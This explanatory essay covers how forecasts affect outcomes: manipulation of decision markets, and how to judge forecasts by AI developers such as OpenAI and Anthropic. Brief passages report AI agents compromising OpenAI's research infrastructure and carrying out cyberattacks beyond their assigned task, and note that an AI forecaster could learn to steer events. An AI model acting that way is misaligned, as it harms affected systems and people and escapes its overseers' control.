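A correct conditional forecast can still mislead someone who has to make a decision. Suppose regulators can halt the development of large AI models, and a halt always halves the risk of a serious accident. Alarming signs appear in 20% of years. Regulators order a halt in 80% of those years and in 10% of the others.

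| | Chance of an accident with a halt | Chance without a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Years with alarming signs | 30% | 60% |
| Other years | 2.5% | 5% |
| All years combined | 21% | 8% |

A forecaster who gives a 21% chance of an accident if regulators order a halt and 8% if they don't will be perfectly calibrated. Regulators mostly order halts in dangerous years, so the higher figure doesn't show that halts cause accidents, as a careless reader might conclude. Judging a halt's effect requires a causal forecast, which gives the probability of an accident if someone imposed a halt, or prevented one, regardless of the circumstances. Here that would be 8% with a halt and 16% without one.

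Forecasters can reduce the difference by giving separate forecasts for years with and without alarming signs. This works only if they know which circumstances affect both the decision and the outcome, and can observe them.

### Decision markets and the option nobody chose

A decision market uses conditional forecasts to make a choice. For each option, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a good result follows. The organisation chooses the option with the highest price and cancels all trades on the others. In *My Best Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the idea's origins to about 1988, when he began thinking about using markets to collect information. He reasoned that information is valuable mainly when it informs a specific decision.

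Nobody learns what would have happened under the rejected options. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, point out that forecasts about those options therefore can't be scored, so experts may have a reason to mislead. Boeken and colleagues give an example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm, in which option A has a 50% chance of success, option B has a 25% chance, and the decision maker will choose whichever has the higher forecast.

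Suppose option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 25% chance. An expert who reports these odds honestly gets A chosen and has an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A dishonest expert says 20% for A and 25% for B, so the decision maker chooses B, and the expert's expected score is 0.19. The forecast for B was exactly right, and nobody can show that the forecast for A was wrong because A was never tried. The dishonest expert gets a better score even though the decision maker's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%.

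Traders in a market face the same temptation. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* gives an example in which a manager is about to hire one of two candidates. An expert can make money by correcting the price for candidate A, but only if the manager hires A. The price for B is already right, so the expert can't profit from it. The expert can push B's price below A's, so that the manager hires A and the expert collects the profit. The false trades in B cost the expert nothing because the market cancels them when B isn't hired.

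One remedy is to choose partly at random. The decision maker could take the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time, then divide each Brier penalty by the probability of the option taken. A penalty on the less likely option is multiplied by ten but applies only a tenth of the time, so on average both forecasts count fully, whichever option looks better. The honest expert's expected total penalty is now 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 and the dishonest expert's is 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53, so lying no longer lowers the expected penalty. Because the choice is random, the results can also show what each option causes, as in a medical trial.

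The method sometimes requires the decision maker to take an option that looks worse, which in this example lowers the overall chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. Taking the worse option only 1% of the time would lower it less, but the penalties for that option would then be multiplied by 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision maker to large losses. The method can't be used for some decisions, since no government would impose or lift a major safety rule at random.

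Another remedy is to pay the expert according to how well things turn out, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. Suppose success pays $100 and the accuracy bonus can't exceed $20. Switching from A to B would cost the expert $25 on average, more than any possible gain in the bonus. Boeken and colleagues prove that the expert then does best by being honest about the chosen option, provided the decision maker knows the smallest possible difference between the options. Experts may also have interests of their own, but the computer scientist Craig Boutilier shows that decision makers can offset these with extra payments if they know exactly what the expert stands to gain.

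Competition between forecasters may avoid both the lottery and the need to know such details. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a scheme in which two or more forecasters gain points only by taking them from each other. If one lies to steer the decision towards an option that is easy to predict, the others find it easy to predict too, so the liar gains nothing. The paper proves that, under this scheme, forecasts for the chosen option will be honest if the decision maker picks a forecaster at random and takes that forecaster's preferred option.

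### Publication and direct control

Forecasters can also change an outcome by acting on it themselves. For example, a builder might say there is a 90% chance of finishing a house by June. The forecast affects the outcome if the client reads it and orders the kitchen early, but the builder can also affect the outcome directly by hiring more workers. Keeping the forecast secret until June would prevent the client from reacting to it, but the builder could still hire more workers.

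Calibration is a particularly poor test of forecasters who directly control the outcome. Suppose a builder can freely set the chance of finishing a house on time anywhere between 10% and 80%, and then reports that chance honestly. The builder will be perfectly calibrated whichever chance they choose. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 10%, so a builder who cared only about the score would deliberately delay the house. In practice, builders have much stronger reasons to finish on time. Even so, a good score would mainly show that they carry out their plans, and would be little evidence that they could predict anyone else's project.

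A conditional forecast helps here too. The client can ask the builder how likely the work is to finish by June with four workers on site, and separately how likely the builder is to employ four. The client can then judge the builder's knowledge of construction from the first answer and the builder's intentions from the second.

### Is the effect large enough to matter?

For many forecasts, the effect is negligible because few people read most forecasts and fewer change their behaviour in response. Suppose raising a forecast by 50 percentage points would raise the probability of the event by only one point, a slope of 0.02. Under the Brier score, the forecast with the best expected score would then be at most one point from the event's resulting probability. If the self-consistent forecast were 90%, exaggerating it would improve the expected score by less than 0.0001, which is too little for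 a forecaster to notice.

Short deadlines reduce the effect further. Boeken and colleagues cite a project that limited its Covid forecasts to short periods so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the results. This makes sense for testing skill, but it excludes the long-range questions that policymakers often care about most.

Even if a forecast's effect on the outcome is small on average, it can be large at a critical point. In the Covid example, raising the forecast from 10% to 40% changes nothing, but raising it from 50% to 51% prevents the wave. A forecast with few readers can also have a large effect if one of them is the official who makes the decision.

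Small incentives may also matter more for AI forecasters than for people, because a system trained on millions of forecasts might learn to exaggerate for a gain of 0.0001, which a person wouldn't. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore recommend training methods that hold the world's reaction fixed while adjusting the forecast. The system then has no incentive to steer events, and its forecasts settle at or near a self-consistent value. If there are several such values, as in the bank examples, where training began determines which one the system reaches.

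## How should forecasts by AI developers and campaigners be judged?

The head of an AI company who forecasts what AI will do next year also decides what the company works on. A campaigner who forecasts a danger may be trying to prevent it. Such forecasters can influence whether their forecasts come true by directing the work themselves, attracting money to a project, provoking rivals into racing for the same goal, or persuading governments to regulate, which may delay the event they forecast. They can also define or report the result in a way that makes a forecast appear to come true or prevents it from being judged.

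It also matters whether a statement is a forecast of what the speaker believes will happen, a goal the speaker is trying to achieve, or promotion meant to win customers, investors or political support, although the same sentence can be all three.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, he announced these dates on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave it new ways to raise money. The timing makes the dates look like promotion, but Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling them "internal goals". He said the company used them to plan its work and might be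 "quite wrong" about them.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, OpenAI said it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't give a success rate, so a system that usually failed at the longer tasks might still qualify.

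OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition, collected the data and announced whether the goal had been met. To estimate how often its agents succeeded, it used an AI classifier and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is consistent with working "under human direction", but not with the common image of an intern who works unsupervised until they have results.

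By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the staff hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI made a lot of progress but weak evidence that its leaders can forecast AI, because they could put more people and computing power into reaching the goal and they decided when they had reached it. It is still some evidence of forecasting skill, since no amount of effort would have produced such a system on time if the technology had been ten years away.

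OpenAI can also choose to miss its next date for having an automated researcher, March 2028. In July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If OpenAI misses the date, the problem may have been harder than it expected, or the company may have decided to wait.

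### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of the code. The first statement was a forecast with a deadline, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

| Code counted | Share written by AI | Date of estimate |
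|---|---|---|
| All code, anywhere | About 40% | September 2025 |
| Code that reaches production, anywhere | 20–25% | September 2025 |
| Code merged into shared codebases at Anthropic | About 50% | October 2025 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | October 2025 |
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | More than 80% | May 2026 |

The first two estimates come from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which gave the prediction an F when The Information asked it for a grade. Ryan Greenblatt made the next two estimates in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. The last is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

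By the September deadline, the prediction had failed on every reading except perhaps the one that includes throwaway scripts. In an interview that autumn, Amodei nevertheless said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". News reports mostly repeated the first answer. The failure to admit the miss troubled Greenblatt more than the miss itself. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public forecasts, marks the prediction "false in the relevant sense".

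Amodei's forecast wasn't terrible, though. Greenblatt takes it to mean about a 65% chance within six months, and estimates that his own forecast would have beaten it by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. When Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit share of the company's merged code. If that share was 3%, a forecast of no change would have been 47 percentage points too low by October, while Amodei's was 40 points too high.

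The dispute continued partly because Anthropic's leaders and researchers were counting different sets of code. The leaders have estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the code, including scripts and experiments. The figure of more than 80% covers only merged code, and the company thinks it is conservative because some of the remaining lines were also generated automatically.

The prediction about "essentially all" code can't be scored, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. But Cherny isn't a typical programmer, since he runs a coding tool.

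The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it helps. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Kwa raises the same doubt about Anthropic's later figures, since AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, or write low-stakes code worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. Anthropic has internal data that could partly settle this.

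### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI", which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on its own for days or weeks. The company sounded more confident in some places it made the forecast than in others.

| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | Could come as early as 2026, or take much longer |
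| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission to the White House | Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's web page about the submission | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | A later essay by Amodei | Could be two years away |
| June 2026 | Amodei's essay on AI policy | Likely if AI keeps scaling for another year or two |

Anthropic's web page attributed the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Greenblatt points out that the essay was much more cautious. The submission itself (Anthropic, 2025) was also more cautious about 2027, although it stated flatly that powerful AI would be built during the current US administration, which ends in January 2029. The January 2026 date comes from Semafor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), the likely window had moved to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

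In November 2025, Greenblatt proposed a test for the strongest version of Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. The forecast would count as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly could not automate any of three things: AI research, the remote scientific work at most companies and labs, or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%, and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If it arrives in time, Greenblatt's Brier penalty will be 0.88 and Anthropic's 0.25. If it doesn't, they will be 0.004 and 0.25.

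Greenblatt also set out earlier milestones so that the forecast could be checked before 2027. He estimated that for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. He expected a speed-up of about 1.75 times by the end of 2026.

So far, events seem to have been closer to the schedule Greenblatt wrote for Anthropic than to his own. He thought that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A year later, the AI 2027 team derived a speed-up of 70% from METR's report on Anthropic. That estimate is uncertain, and AI may be helping with parts of research other than engineering, so it doesn't prove that engineers are ten times as fast. But Greenblatt also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, and OpenAI and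 Anthropic together reached that by July 2026.

The forecast was also part of an argument for government action. In the same submission, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and much wider use of AI by federal agencies. Officials who expect powerful AI within two years have more reason to agree. When the White House published its AI Action Plan, Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its submission. This is the company's own account, and officials may have wanted more power stations regardless of when they expected powerful AI.

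### Campaigning against one's own forecast

Lifland and colleagues forecast superhuman AI researchers for 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. These positions are consistent, because the forecast describes what they expect without a slowdown. But the forecast can be scored only if the slowdown they called for doesn't happen.

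A forecast of what AI will achieve if nobody interferes may also get an unfair score if it is checked only in cases where nobody did. Suppose AI would have a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2028 without interference. Governments notice when progress is fast, so they impose a pause in half of the cases where AI is on course to reach the milestone and in a tenth of the others. AI then reaches the milestone in only 45% of the cases with no pause (0.30 out of 0.66). A forecaster who correctly said 60% would seem overconfident, because the pauses removed many of the cases in which AI would have reached the milestone.

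The word "substantial" is also open to argument. OpenAI's two-week pause presumably doesn't count, but it is less clear whether a voluntary agreement to delay model releases by a few months would. If the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, its forecasters will be tempted to call the slowdown substantial, and their critics will be tempted to disagree.

AI developers now campaign too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a chance of at least 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A month later, he co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, which said that the world should have the option of a pause and that Anthropic would expect to join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) put this more strongly, describing the piece as urging an industry-wide pause while Anthropic prepared to sell shares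 to the public.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, some readers saw this as marketing before the share sale and others as far too weak. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can attract investors. But Amodei had also called for the government to block the release of models that fail safety tests, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. His commercial interests could bias his forecasts in either direction, so evaluators can't assume that the forecasts are too high or too low.

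### Readership and influence

It is easier to show that people read a forecast than that it changed what they did. Amodei's September essay has some of the better evidence of influence. After he published it, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman committed OpenAI to letting in independent evaluators, as Amodei had proposed. But the essay may not have been the cause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman saying that slowing down had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. A recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, had alarmed both companies. The essay didn't persuade President Trump, who rejected a slowdown.

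The AI 2027 scenario has influenced other forecasters. Greenblatt worked out what Anthropic's forecast implied for 2026 by compressing the scenario's timeline to about 60% of its length. Epoch AI describes AI Digest's survey as a way to track something like the "AI 2027 worldview". Agreement among these forecasters is less informative because some of them start from the same scenario.

Investment in AI has grown even faster than Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in "Situational Awareness", but this does not show that the essay influenced investors. Investment would also have grown if the essay had been right and no investor had read it. Better evidence would be a record showing that the essay was one reason for a particular decision by an investor or official. The same applies to AI 2027, since a government official who read the scenario may have ignored it or already agreed with it.

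### Control over the measure

A developer can affect a forecast's score without changing what its AI can do. For example, OpenAI voided a question in AI Digest's survey by dropping its risk rating for persuasion. The median respondent had given a 40% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high. Including the question would have changed the Brier score for forecasts of OpenAI's ratings from 0.26 to 0.23 if the persuasion rating had stayed the same, or to 0.28 if it had risen.

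One lost question hardly matters, and a company can have good reasons to reorganise its risk ratings. But if companies tended to drop measures on which they were about to look bad, the remaining questions would make AI seem safer than it was, and forecasters who had expected trouble would lose questions they were about to get right. Forecasters in this survey seem to have worried too much about this. Some expected OpenAI to avoid raising its risk ratings, but it raised all three that remained.

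A benchmark result also depends on which models get tested. In the same survey, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top RE-Bench score, on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them, which is partly why the median forecast for RE-Bench looks almost perfect.

Developers also decide which benchmarks to work on. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on it. A forecast of a high score is more likely to be right on a benchmark like that than on one where nobody is trying to raise scores. AI systems also do some of the grading inside the companies. When Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks had reached 76%, another copy of Claude had judged which sessions succeeded.

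### Betting with inside knowledge

Prediction markets let people profit directly from inside information. For example, a contract that pays $1 if an AI company releases its next model in June might sell for 30 cents. An employee who knows that the launch is scheduled for June 20 can buy it and expect to make almost 70 cents. This is unfair to whoever sells the contract, but it makes the price a more accurate forecast.

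A manager who can move the launch date has a worse temptation, because the manager could buy the opposite contracts at 70 cents each, postpone the launch to July, and make 30 cents on each. The price was a reasonable forecast until the manager had a financial reason to make it wrong. Benchmark questions carry similar risks, because staff know their model's scores before the public does and may be able to choose whether to publish them.

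Someone who looked only at trading profits would count both the employee and the manager as skilled forecasters. Organisers of markets and tournaments can reduce the problem by barring people from questions about their own employer, or by letting them forecast without money and reporting their answers separately. Separate reporting is better where possible because it keeps their information.

### What insiders know

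Developers' forecasts are worth considering because developers have seen evidence that other people haven't. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos Preview model before outsiders could, and they could see how often it succeeded at their own work and how quickly its success rate was changing. The finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed surprised most outside forecasters, but it would have surprised someone who worked there less.

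Developers' forecasts can also be too cautious. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its Navier–Stokes solution, which came in September 2026, was a bigger discovery than it had forecast for that year. Readers who had discounted the forecast as hype would have underestimated progress even more than OpenAI did.

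*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it checked had overestimated AI, but its author warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI. In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which the collection marks mostly false. In 2025, he said superintelligence might come that year, or "next year for sure".

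Some insider forecasts leave out a detail that determines whether they were right. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, but he didn't specify a success rate. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of about three hours with an 80% success rate.

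A developer's record could be used to correct for bias in their forecasts. Amodei's prediction about code implied a middle estimate of about four and a half months, but after 14 months Anthropic could confirm only that the AI-written share of merged code was above 80%. That suggests multiplying Amodei's waiting times by at least three, which would move Anthropic's date for powerful AI from early 2027 to 2030 or later. But OpenAI reported reaching its intern goal on time, which would suggest no correction. Two cases are far too few to establish a correction, and they differ in how much control the company had over the outcome.

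### How to allow for influence

The simplest remedy is to ask for the goal and the forecast separately. Pachocki helpfully described OpenAI's dates as internal goals, but that description didn't include how likely the company thought it was to meet them. A statement such as "Our goal is March 2028, and we think there is a 50% chance that we will reach it" would include both.

Even that figure combines a judgement about technology with one about the company's own choices. OpenAI might believe, for example, that it has a 70% chance of success at full speed, a 20% chance if it slows down, and a 40% chance of slowing down. The overall chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. A regulator needs the separate numbers because it can affect whether the company slows down.

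A forecast's condition has to be precise. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. According to the company's data, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI offset about 85% of the decline by shifting computing to other models. A forecast that applied only "if OpenAI does not restrict its leading model" would have been void, although total training had hardly changed. A condition based on the total computing used for research would be better.

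Someone other than the developer should decide whether the forecast came true. Amodei has proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, mainly to check safety practices. These evaluators could also judge forecasts about internal progress, using definitions fixed in advance, and publish a verdict even when the data must stay secret. An outside body should appoint them, because their independence would be limited if the company chose them and could end their access.

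Developers and campaigners who make forecasts should also disclose what they stand to gain, how much control they have over the outcome, what they are asking governments to do, and whether they have already seen relevant results. Anthropic has gone public, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, so its forecasts can now move its share price, which makes disclosure more important. Disclosure helps readers judge which way a forecast is likely to be biased, though it doesn't correct the bias.

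The most informative approach may be to ask insiders and outsiders the same questions on the same day, including some about other companies. If Anthropic's staff forecast OpenAI's and Google's next models better than outsiders do, they probably understand AI better, since they have little control over those results. If they do better only on Anthropic's own milestones, their advantage could come from private information or from control over the results. Questions about a model that Anthropic has finished but not released would help separate these explanations, because its staff can no longer change what that model can do.

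Stricter judging could also encourage executives to make only vague forecasts. Greenblatt worries that criticising Amodei's prediction will have this effect. He suggests praising company leaders who admit when they are wrong and who make specific forecasts for the next 3 to 12 months, such as which engineering tasks AI will be able to do alone.
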